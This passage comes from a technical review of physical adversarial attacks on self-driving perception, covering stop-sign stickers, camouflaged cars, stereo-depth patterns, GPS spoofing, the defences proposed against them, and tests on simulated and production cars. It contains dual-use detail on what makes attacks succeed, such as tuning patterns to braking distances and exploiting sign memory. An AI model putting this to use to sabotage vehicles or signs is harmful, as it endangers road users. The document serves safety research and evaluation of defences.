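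The objects were tested at 7 metres in 100 KITTI scenes, using networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera and lidar networks missed the object. The cone and the bench succeeded in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97%. A cone with random dents of similar size succeeded in only 8%, so the optimisation accounted for nearly all of the effect.

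The physical tests were less complete. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed adversarial cube in 107 of 108 frames and an ordinary cube in 15 of 99. After losing access to the vehicle, the team tested both sensors on a small printed adversarial cone on a model road. Both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the combined system found an ordinary cone at 19. These positions correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. In simulation, a car driven by Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

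A separate emergency brake using radar or ultrasound might still prevent such a crash. Cao and colleagues didn't assume it would, citing a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

Wrapping a car in printed vinyl can't produce this attack because the bodywork keeps its shape. A lidar network that can detect an obstacle even when the camera does not is therefore probably the strongest cross-check available against vehicle camouflage. This is an inference from how the sensors work, since Cao and colleagues avoided full-size cars, which they considered too hard to print. Many driver-assistance cars have no lidar and can't use this check.

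### Depth from two cameras

A pair of cameras can measure distance more cheaply. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates its distance $Z$ from the horizontal shift $d$ between them:

$$Z = \frac{f B}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the distance between the cameras. This looks like a good check on a detector, because a camouflaged car is still a solid object at some distance.

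Repeating patterns can cause false matches because one stripe looks like the next. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a car 12 metres away shifts by 7 pixels between the two images. If its stripes repeat every 3 pixels in the image and the software matches each stripe to its neighbour, it measures a shift of 10 or 4 pixels and calculates a distance of 8.4 or 21 metres.

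In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues turned this kind of error into an attack that needs no machine learning. They trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration in stereo cameras. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that fuses stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer.

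According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was. Ordinary striped fences can cause the same error. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The team also showed the attack at up to 40 km/h in the CARLA simulator.

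Making a car seem closer causes needless braking. To help hide a car, the pattern would have to make it seem further away, which the ZED2 result suggests is possible. Either way, painted patterns can affect a depth check that relies on cameras. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose one that uses the similarity scores of competing matches to detect and suppress doubtful depth estimates.

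Checks that compare camera views directly may miss a pattern painted on a car, because the pattern is part of the scene and every camera records it in the right place. *AD$^2$* (2026), for example, proposes a network that learns how overlapping cameras and successive frames normally agree, and flags images that break the agreement. This is better suited to an attack that alters one camera's image.

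### Stored maps for stop signs

A map does not depend on how the sign looks, so no sticker or poster can change the map. If it records a stop line 40 metres ahead, the car can prepare to stop whether or not the camera detects the sign. The check takes almost no computing time. Some production cars have a more limited form of this protection, because they keep a detected sign in memory after the camera loses it.

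The case for maps rests on this reasoning more than on attack tests. None of the stop-sign experiments described so far used a map to check the detector, so they provide no detection or false-alarm rates for map checks to compare with those of other defences. The likely failures are fairly clear, though. If a town removes a sign, a car with an old map stops needlessly and may surprise the driver behind. If roadworkers put up a temporary sign, the map won't show it, so the car depends entirely on the camera.

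Suppose a map is missing 2% of stop signs and a sticker hides a sign from the camera 80% of the time. For a sign chosen at random, the combined failure rate is 1.6%. But if an attacker picks a new or temporary sign that isn't on the map, the rate is 80%, so the average is a poor measure of the risk from a targeted attack.

Checking a sign against a map also requires the car to know where it is. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes transmitters that overpower satellite signals with counterfeit ones, so that a GPS receiver calculates the wrong position. In simulation, one such attack moved the calculated position by hundreds of kilometres. Comparing GPS with wheel speed and nearby landmarks should expose a jump that large, but a shift of 30 metres could be enough to assign a sign to the wrong junction. Few people who put stickers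 on signs would also counterfeit GPS signals. Maps also can't help detect a camouflaged car in traffic, because the car moves.

### Rules about shape and colour

A sticker in the middle of a stop sign leaves the sign's outline intact. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a defence that uses this fact. An ordinary classifier labels the sign, while other networks examine only its border or only its contents. Before the border check, a conventional image-processing method separates the sign from the background and keeps only the border pixels.

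Two kinds of rules connect the answers. One treats a feature as sufficient ("if it's an octagon, it's a stop sign"), and the other treats it as necessary ("if it's a stop sign, it's an octagon"). KEMLP weighs them as

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_* \mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big).$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a stop sign and 0 otherwise, $s_*$ is the main classifier's output, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the outputs of the sufficient and necessary checks. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true. The $w$ terms are learned weights, and $b_o$ is a learned bias.

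Suppose a sticker makes the main classifier output 0, while both octagon checks output 1. With no bias, the exponent is $w_i + w_j$ for "stop sign" and $w_* + w_j$ for "no stop sign". If $w_i$ is 3 and $w_*$ is 2, the probability of a stop sign is 73%. The necessary rule's weight, $w_j$, cancels out, so that rule can't recover a missed sign. It helps when the classifier reports a stop sign on something that isn't an octagon, as in some appearing attacks.

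Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 40 stop-sign images with the RP2 stickers added digitally. The main classifier got 2 right, and KEMLP got 35. Two classifiers trained on small adversarial rectangles got 36 and 13 right without rules, and both got all 40 with KEMLP. On nearly 3,900 clean images of 12 types of sign, KEMLP's rules lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 98.3%, or about 43 extra mistakes.

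These results probably overstate KEMLP's robustness. The team tried several settings for the assumed share of attacked images and reported the best one for each kind of attack. The stickers predated KEMLP, and the team did not compute an attack through the whole pipeline because parts of it have no gradients. They trained a second network to imitate KEMLP's outputs and attacked that network, but only with image changes other than stickers. An attacker could also replace the steps that lack gradients with smooth approximations, as Tramèr and colleagues did with other defences. Even when faint noise targeted only the main classifier, KEMLP's accuracy fell to 72% for changes of up to 8 brightness steps and to 26% for changes of up to 32.

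The paper also proves that accuracy rises quickly with the number of checks. In its simplest case, with $n$ checks of each kind, the accuracy is at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is how often a check responds when it should and $\epsilon$ how often it responds when it shouldn't. Five checks of each kind with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 would guarantee 97%. However, the proof assumes that the checks make independent errors even under attack. A sticker that crosses the edge of the sign could upset every check that uses the outline.

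KEMLP also starts from a cropped sign. After a hiding attack, the detector produces no box to crop, so a car would have to search the whole image for octagons, which look blurred at a distance and narrow from the side. If that search worked, it could handle a poster that covers a sign's whole face, which masking and cleaning cannot. The shape rules would also have to vary by country, since Japanese stop signs are triangles.

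### Motion that fits the class

A car's movement is too varied for rules of this kind, so Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, trained a network to learn it. Their defence, PercepGuard, predicts an object's class using only the tracker's sequence of boxes, each with a position, height and width. If a track labelled "person" has the wide boxes and quick movements of a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It doesn't use the pixels, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker made the pattern.

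On recorded driving video, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of patch attacks that changed an object's class, with false alarms on at most 5% of normal tracks. Detection fell to 85.6% against an adaptive attacker who also reshaped the bounding boxes to look like a person's. Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised detection to 99% in the CARLA simulator, because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a fast car. In real-world tests with patches shown on a screen or by a projector, Man and colleagues detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

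Other groups have had mixed results. *Fight Fire with Fire*, the defensive-patch study, also tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians, and reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.781. The rates originally reported for PercepGuard would give an F1 score of about 0.97 if there were equal numbers of attacked and clean tracks. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports few false alarms and high detection of a basic attack on cameras that follow a single target, but attributes the low false-alarm rate partly to its scenes being simpler than road traffic.

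*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that PercepGuard was not designed to detect. The attack shifts an object's boxes slightly, without changing its class, to mislead the car about where the object is going. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *VOGUES* addresses hijacked tracks by estimating an object's parts separately and checking that they behave consistently over time. It reports a 96.8% detection rate with 3.3% false alarms, and adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those used in earlier tracker attacks.

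These checks cannot catch a successful hiding attack, because an object without boxes has no track to examine. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. That could expose a pattern that works only at some distances, much as AdROD-II reacts to an object that vanishes abruptly, but it would miss a pattern that works from the first frame. For a camouflaged car, lidar or radar could supply the missing track, because a solid object that stays 20 metres ahead at 50 km/h is almost certainly a vehicle, even if the camera detector misses it.

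## Simulated drives past an attacked sign or behind an attacked car

Trackers, maps and emergency brakes all act after the detector, so a car may still stop even if the detector misses the sign in most frames. Whether it stops depends largely on where in the approach the misses occur. Testing this by letting real cars run stop signs would be unsafe, so researchers mostly use driving simulators.

### How a missed frame becomes a missed stop

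A car stops for a sign in four stages. The detector finds the sign in single frames, the tracker opens a track after several detections in a row, the planner picks a stopping point, and the controller applies the brakes. The track has to exist before the car reaches its braking distance,

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with hard braking of 6 m/s², $d$ is 15 metres. If the car first notices the sign closer than that, it will cross the line however well the detector works from then on.

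Wang and colleagues illustrate the argument with the SIB stickers. At 20 to 25 metres, YOLOv3 found the stickered sign in only 38% of frames, compared with 80% for a clean sign. At 15 to 20 metres, it found the stickered sign in 90% of frames, and a car at 30 mph covers those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or 11 frames at 30 frames per second.

The tracker in Baidu Apollo opens a track after four detections in a row. If misses are independent, it has about a 98% chance of doing so within the 11 frames. Apollo deletes a track after six misses in a row, and at this miss rate the chance of missing any given six frames is less than one in a million. Apollo therefore opens a track in time, and the car stops. The misses beyond 20 metres did no harm because the car still had room to brake.

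### Real footage in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested this argument on five combinations of attack and detector. The attacks were RP2, SIB and FTE, a more recent stop-sign attack. The team took the detection rates for nine distance ranges from their phone videos of printed signs, mentioned earlier.

A car then drove in the SVL simulator, which supplied the sign's true position in every frame. The software randomly dropped detections at the rate measured at each distance on the real road. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The test is therefore closed-loop from the tracker onwards, but the detector never processes a simulated image.

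The team made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. None of the attacks caused a violation, although their average miss rates ranged from 5% to 71%.

That result covers fewer cases than it seems to, because the team's later results exclude speeds at which the car also ran clean signs. This removes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with an earlier table in the same paper, which gives a clean violation rate of 0% at all three speeds. The attack with the 71% miss rate, RP2 on YOLOv2, therefore seems to have had a fair test only at 25 mph. Ten runs is also a small sample. An attack that worked 25% of the time would still produce ten safe stops in a row about 6% of the time.

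Dropping detections independently also makes tracking easier. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in half of 40 frames. If the misses are scattered at random, a run of six occurs only about one time in four. If they come in a single block of 20, a tracker that deletes a track after six consecutive misses always loses the sign. Real misses tend to cluster, so the simulation may have understated the effect of the attacks.

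### Fitting the pattern to the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the sign sizes that attackers use when they optimise a pattern. Earlier attacks drew sizes uniformly from some range. In a real approach at constant speed, small sizes are much more common. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, and it follows that the share of frames at each size is

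$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

The stop sign from earlier is 150 pixels wide at 5 metres. The car drives 12.5 metres while the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels, but only 1.25 metres while it grows from 120 to 150. At constant speed, the camera records ten times as many frames in the first range, but sampling widths uniformly gives both ranges equal weight.

The earlier attacks were also optimised for distances shorter than the braking distance, where hiding the sign achieves nothing. A test on simulated images compared RP2 optimised for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide with RP2 optimised only for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide. The narrower range raised the miss rate at 10 to 15 metres from 0% to 68%. It lowered the miss rate at 4 to 5 metres from 99% to 7%, but this hardly matters to an attacker.

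SysAdv corrects both faults by sampling sign sizes $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$, and by using only the sizes at which the sign appears between the braking distance and the furthest distance at which the detector can find a clean sign. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both (SysAdv) |
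|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raise the average from 0% to 72%, but either one alone has little effect except against YOLOv2. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph came from a version with an added smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, the car stopped every time.

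YOLOv5's detection rates explain why speed makes such a difference.

| Distance | Clean sign | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |
| 20–25 m | 99% | 88% | 7% |
| 25–30 m | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |

At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, but it has hardly detected the sign by the time it is that close. At 25 mph it needs about 10 metres, so it can still respond to detections made between 15 and 10 metres away, where the detector finds the sign almost every time. Approaching at 25 mph would have protected this car almost completely without any change to the detector.

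Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and the brakes for FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. Across six settings, the original attack caused violations in an average of 18% of runs and SysAdv in 98%. The original attack succeeded only with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², at which the car needs 36 metres to stop. YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only 25% of frames at 35 to 40 metres. They give no clean violation rate for these settings, so some of the original attack's violations might have happened without a patch.

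The failure of the older attacks also does not extend to other objects. When a pedestrian wore an adversarial T-shirt, the original attack already led to collisions in 47% of runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. Wu and colleagues chose SysAdv for their tests of AdROD partly because of its system-level effect.

### A textured stop sign in CARLA

Wang and colleagues left defences to later work. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) tested two simple defences in a closed-loop CARLA simulation that included the camera, detector and brakes. They gave the simulator's stop sign five new textures modelled on published attacks, including ShapeShifter, RP2 and two patterns by Lu's team. They made the textures in an image editor and don't describe computing them against the car's own detector, so these attacks are weak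 by the field's standards.

All five textures lowered the sign's detection score, which was 75% without an attack. The driving tests used the most effective texture, which was based on a pattern by Lu's team. The car drove at 85 km/h and braked with constant force once the detector's confidence in the sign passed a threshold. It stopped 4.3 metres before the clean sign and 10.3 metres past the attacked one. If the car braked equally hard in both runs, the 14.6-metre difference means it reacted about 0.6 seconds later to the attacked sign. The same delay would matter less at the speeds Wang and colleagues tested, because the car would cover only 7 to 10 metres in that time.

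One mitigation adjusts the braking force. The car estimates the distance to the sign from the height of its bounding box and calculates the deceleration needed to stop within that distance. If it detects the sign 38 metres away at 85 km/h, it must brake at 7.3 m/s². At 25 metres it would need 11.2 m/s², above the 9.8 m/s² that the team takes as the maximum for a typical car.

With adjusted braking, the car stopped 7.0 metres before the attacked sign. This is farther from the sign than it had stopped when the sign was clean, so the original constant braking must have been well below the car's full braking force. The method compensates for late detection but does not prevent it, and it would not help a car that already brakes as hard as it can.

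The other mitigation adds a side camera, and the car brakes fully as soon as that camera detects the sign. With this change, the car stopped 3.0 metres before the attacked sign. However, both cameras record the same texture, and an attacker could also optimise it for the side camera's view, as attackers already do for oblique angles.

The team also tested both mitigations together at five sign positions in three simulated towns, and reports that the car reliably detected the attacked signs and braked. In one test, the car began braking 25.6 metres from the sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. If it was again travelling at 85 km/h and slowed steadily, it needed 30 metres to stop and ended up past the sign. The paper gives no stopping positions for these tests, and for the main comparison it gives only one per condition, with no measure of variation between runs.

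### Defences for OpenPilot and YOLO on recorded images

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, but they used stored photographs and video, with no closed-loop tests. They tested stop-sign detection with YOLOv8 and distance estimation with Supercombo, the network OpenPilot uses to follow the car ahead.

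Misjudging the distance to the car ahead can be as dangerous as missing the car, because adaptive cruise control sets the speed from that distance and may accelerate if the estimate is too large. With a pattern placed over a car less than 20 metres ahead, the average error was 34.5 metres for Auto-PGD, a strong version of projected gradient descent, and 29.6 metres for CAP-Attack. Random noise caused an error of only 0.3 metres.

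However, CAP-Attack changes its pattern as the video plays, which paint can't do. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) introduced the attack and describes how an attacker can use malware to alter the camera image before it reaches the network. The distance results therefore apply more to a hacked car than to a car driving behind a painted one.

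The table shows how the defences performed against RP2 stickers on stop signs and CAP-Attack on the car ahead. A positive error means the car ahead seems further away than it is.

| Defence | Stop-sign AP50 | Distance error, 0–20 m | Distance error, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | +29.6 m | +6.8 m |
| Median blur | 89.5 | +25.6 m | +2.0 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 87.4 | +4.7 m | −21.4 m |
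| Fewer brightness levels | 89.0 | +28.2 m | +0.6 m |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 82.0 | +4.9 m | +0.8 m |
| Contrastive learning | 90.2–93.3 | – | – |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 93.7 | +8.4 m | −4.1 m |

Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and different images differently. It helped a little with stickers. The diffusion model helped most but took one to two seconds per image. A car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres in that time, which could be the entire distance it has available for braking.

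Adversarial training gave mixed results on signs. Under the sticker attack, AP50 fell from 89.0 to 82.0, but the share of signs detected rose from 84% to 89%. Results depended heavily on the attack used in training. A detector trained only on RP2 stickers scored 40.8 against a one-step gradient attack, compared with 72.7 for the detector without adversarial training.

The stop-sign attacks look unreliable. Random noise lowered AP50 to 70.5, whereas Auto-PGD left it at 95.1. An optimised attack should lower AP50 at least as much as random noise of the same strength, so either the noise was much stronger or the optimisation failed. Because Auto-PGD had so little effect here, a high score against it is weak evidence that a defence works.

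The distance errors are also hard to interpret because they are averages in which positive and negative errors cancel, so the average can be near zero even when single frames have large errors. At long range, the adversarially trained network had an average error of −43 metres under random noise, but below 2 metres under all three stronger attacks. Chen and Wang's team attribute the large error to a trade-off between near and far accuracy, but that wouldn't explain why only random noise caused it.

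The team tested the retrained networks on stored attack images and doesn't describe computing new attacks against those networks. The adversarial training results are therefore probably closer to a transfer test than to a white-box test.

### Closed-loop drives behind another car

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, an overlapping team (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied how such distance errors affect a moving car. They ran OpenPilot in the MetaDrive simulator, approaching a slower car at 50 mph. They added an error directly to OpenPilot's distance estimate instead of rendering a patch. The error started at 10 metres when the car ahead was within 80 metres and grew to 38 metres once it was within 20 metres. The false distance still affected the braking and the next camera image, so the rest of the loop was closed.

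When nothing intervened, all 120 runs with this error ended in an accident, mostly a collision with the car ahead. Without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly. At a distance of about 2 metres, OpenPilot could no longer detect the car ahead and accelerated into it.

Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it relied on the same false distance. A simulated driver prevented 40% when reacting after 2.5 seconds and 53% when reacting after 1 second. These results support the earlier case for checking the camera against a separate sensor.

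The simulated drives probably overstate how well a real emergency brake would work, because the simulated sensor always gave the true distance. The simulated brake also acted early. Under the paper's formula, a car going 50 mph behind one going 30 mph starts braking at 90% force when a collision is still 5.9 seconds away, a gap of about 53 metres.

Simulated drives like these have not yet established how often a painted car would cause a crash because the detector missed it. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the FCA, DTA and ACTIVE attacks as having shown no system-level effect. The paper's own camouflage keeps the car visible to the detector but shifts its detected box a little further in each frame as the viewing angle changes, so the car seems to be cutting in. The planning software braked hard in up to 87.5% of cases. These tests used recorded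 nuScenes scenes, so the braking could not change the next image.

*ControlLoc* (2024) also moves boxes instead of erasing them. When the researchers fed tracker errors measured in physical tests into a simulated car driven by Apollo, the car collided or made a needless emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average. A shifted box may be harder for the rest of the driving system to correct than a missing one, because the tracker keeps receiving detections and has no missing ones to fill in.

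Detecting the other vehicle doesn't guarantee a safe response either. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined collisions in which other vehicles moved dangerously but carried no adversarial pattern. One driving network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them. A car could therefore still crash even if a defence fully restored detection.

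### Rendered light and secret software

The tests differ in which images the detector processes and in whether the car can react.

| Study | Source of the images or errors | Does the car's reaction change what comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Detection rates from filmed signs | Yes, from the tracker onwards |
| Romano Martinez and colleagues | Images rendered in CARLA | Yes |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Stored photographs and video | No |
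| Chen, Xiao and colleagues | Rendered images with a false distance added afterwards | Yes |
| Ju and colleagues | Recorded scenes with a rendered camouflage | No |

A simulator makes it easy to repeat a drive and change one thing at a time. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* to find out why some attacks on complete driving programs fail. In the CARLA simulator, patches on the road made all three programs they tested stop the car. Patches meant to steer the car misled the networks in two programs, but the car stayed in its lane. When the team switched off one program's rule for following GPS waypoints and repeated the drive, the same kind of patch made the car leave its lane. The rule had been protecting the car, which would have been hard to discover from a road test alone.

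Simulated lighting is harder to trust. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of the patches, so Wong and colleagues turned off lighting effects on them. Even then, a patch stopped the car only if they had corrected its colours for the simulator during optimisation. A pattern that fails in a simulator might therefore work on a road, or the reverse, and a defence may seem to work only because of the rendering. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by filming real prints, but they filmed with a phone on sunny days, so their detection rates don't cover rain, darkness or a car's own camera.

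A simulator cannot reproduce software that its users have never seen. Wang and colleagues assembled their car from public parts, and changing only the tracker and brakes moved the original FTE attack's violation rate between 0% and 50%. Carmakers generally keep these settings secret. Wang and colleagues also did not simulate the sign memory that some production cars have, which could make the car stop in many of the runs where SysAdv caused a violation.

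## Tests on production cars

Researchers can't inspect a production car's detector, so they rely on transfer attacks. They put up a sign, drive past it and note what the dashboard shows. A change in the display counts as a system-level success, but it is not evidence of whether the car would have braked.

### Speed-limit signs on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman reported the first adversarial-sign attack on a production car's own sign reader. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no others. They altered each sign so that their own classifier, trained on German signs, would read a different limit. They used only shades of grey, which made the changes look like wear or sun damage.

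The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool a car, so they screened them before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and at angles of up to 45 degrees, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers picked the final set from these by hand.

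Morgulis and colleagues then drove a car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and did so on almost every lap. These signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so a typical altered sign would probably fool it much less often. Some signs froze the sign reader for about a minute, which the team counted as a success. They counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it, even though that is the goal of a hiding attack.

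*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) introduced FTE, one of the attacks in the simulated drives described earlier. FTE computes its patterns on YOLOv5, adding blur and low resolution to the simulated views to imitate a camera in a moving car. The researchers tried two versions on a new 2021-model car that read only speed-limit signs, one meant to hide the sign and the other to make the car misread it. Both worked, and the car did not show the correct limit after passing an altered 40 km/h sign. But the FTE team later confirmed to other researchers that it had tried each attack on the car only once.

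### Thirty combinations on four recent models

Wang and colleagues, who developed SysAdv, carried out the broadest test so far and presented it in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the makers, they name five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

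Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. C1 recognized only stop signs, C2 recognized both types, and C3 and C4 recognized only speed-limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, they tested RP2, SIB and FTE stickers, each computed on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. None of the original attack code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors.

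The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign before the car passed it. A speed-limit sign normally appears on the display only as the car passes it, so an attack on one succeeded if the new limit didn't appear then.

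Only two of the 30 combinations worked. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5 each hid the sign from C2's stop-sign reader in all three runs, while the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. However, the two rates measure different things, because the original papers counted single frames on research detectors and Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

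The original transfer rates did not predict which attack would do best. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had already fooled a production car, but it failed against all four cars in these tests. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but accounted for one of the two successes.

Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as low as 37% when all three runs succeeded, and as high as 63% when all three failed. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the car already has many chances to detect the sign each time it approaches. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed too much.

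They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all five brands, one of which they didn't test. Without the untested brand, the share falls to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even this lower range assumes that every model of a brand uses the same software.

### Cars that remember signs

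While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory after they are removed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had stood. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

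These cars store the sign's type and position until they have passed that position, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker would have deleted the sign within about three seconds. An attack that hides a sign from these cars therefore has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear only has to work once.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures. Suppose the car needs to detect a sign for a time $t$ to memorise it. If it can detect the sign from a distance $d$ and drives at speed $v$, the approach contains

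$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

windows in which it could memorise the sign. A hiding attack that succeeds in window $j$ with probability $h_j$ has to succeed in all of them, and an appearing attack with probabilities $a_j$ has to succeed in at least one. If the windows are independent, the success rates for the whole approach are

$$H = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j , \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j) .$$

For example, if each attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five independent windows, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵) and an appearing attack succeeds 96.9% of the time. When the two attacks have equal rates in each window, appearing is never harder than hiding, because hiding must work in every window and appearing must work in only one.

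The average also doesn't show where in the approach an attack fails. A pattern that never works in the first half of the approach but always works in the second averages 50%, even though it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack.

Studies usually report success rates $f_i$ for $n$ distance bands instead of windows. Each band then covers $m/n$ windows, and the hiding measure becomes

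$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} .$$

Wang and colleagues applied it to printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows white-box attacks on research detectors.

| Attack and detector | Lowest rate in any distance band | Average over all bands | With sign memory |
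|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The results depend heavily on the memorisation time, which nobody has measured precisely. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The formula also treats the share of frames in which the car misses the sign as the probability that the sign stays hidden for a whole window. The true success rate could be lower, because a car might still memorise a sign that it misses in half the frames. Clustered misses would raise the rate.

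The measure also counts late detections as failures of the attack, which is a bigger problem for judging safety. RP2 scored badly mainly because YOLOv2 found the sign within 15 metres, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. If only the bands from 15 to 30 metres count, RP2's success rate under the same formula, with a one-second memorisation time, rises from 15% to 85%. FTE's rises only from 7% to 19%, because YOLOv5 found its sign at 15 to 20 metres in almost every frame. Sign memory would therefore protect the dashboard display from RP2 much better than it would protect a car that has to stop.

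### Whether memory explains the failed attacks

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason why so few attacks worked. When they applied their measure to patterns transferred to six research detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, not far above the 6.67% on production cars. But the 12.6% assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The car tests were run at 5 mph, where the measure would give a much lower figure, so the match is weak evidence for their explanation.

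The results for the individual cars don't fit the explanation well either.

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

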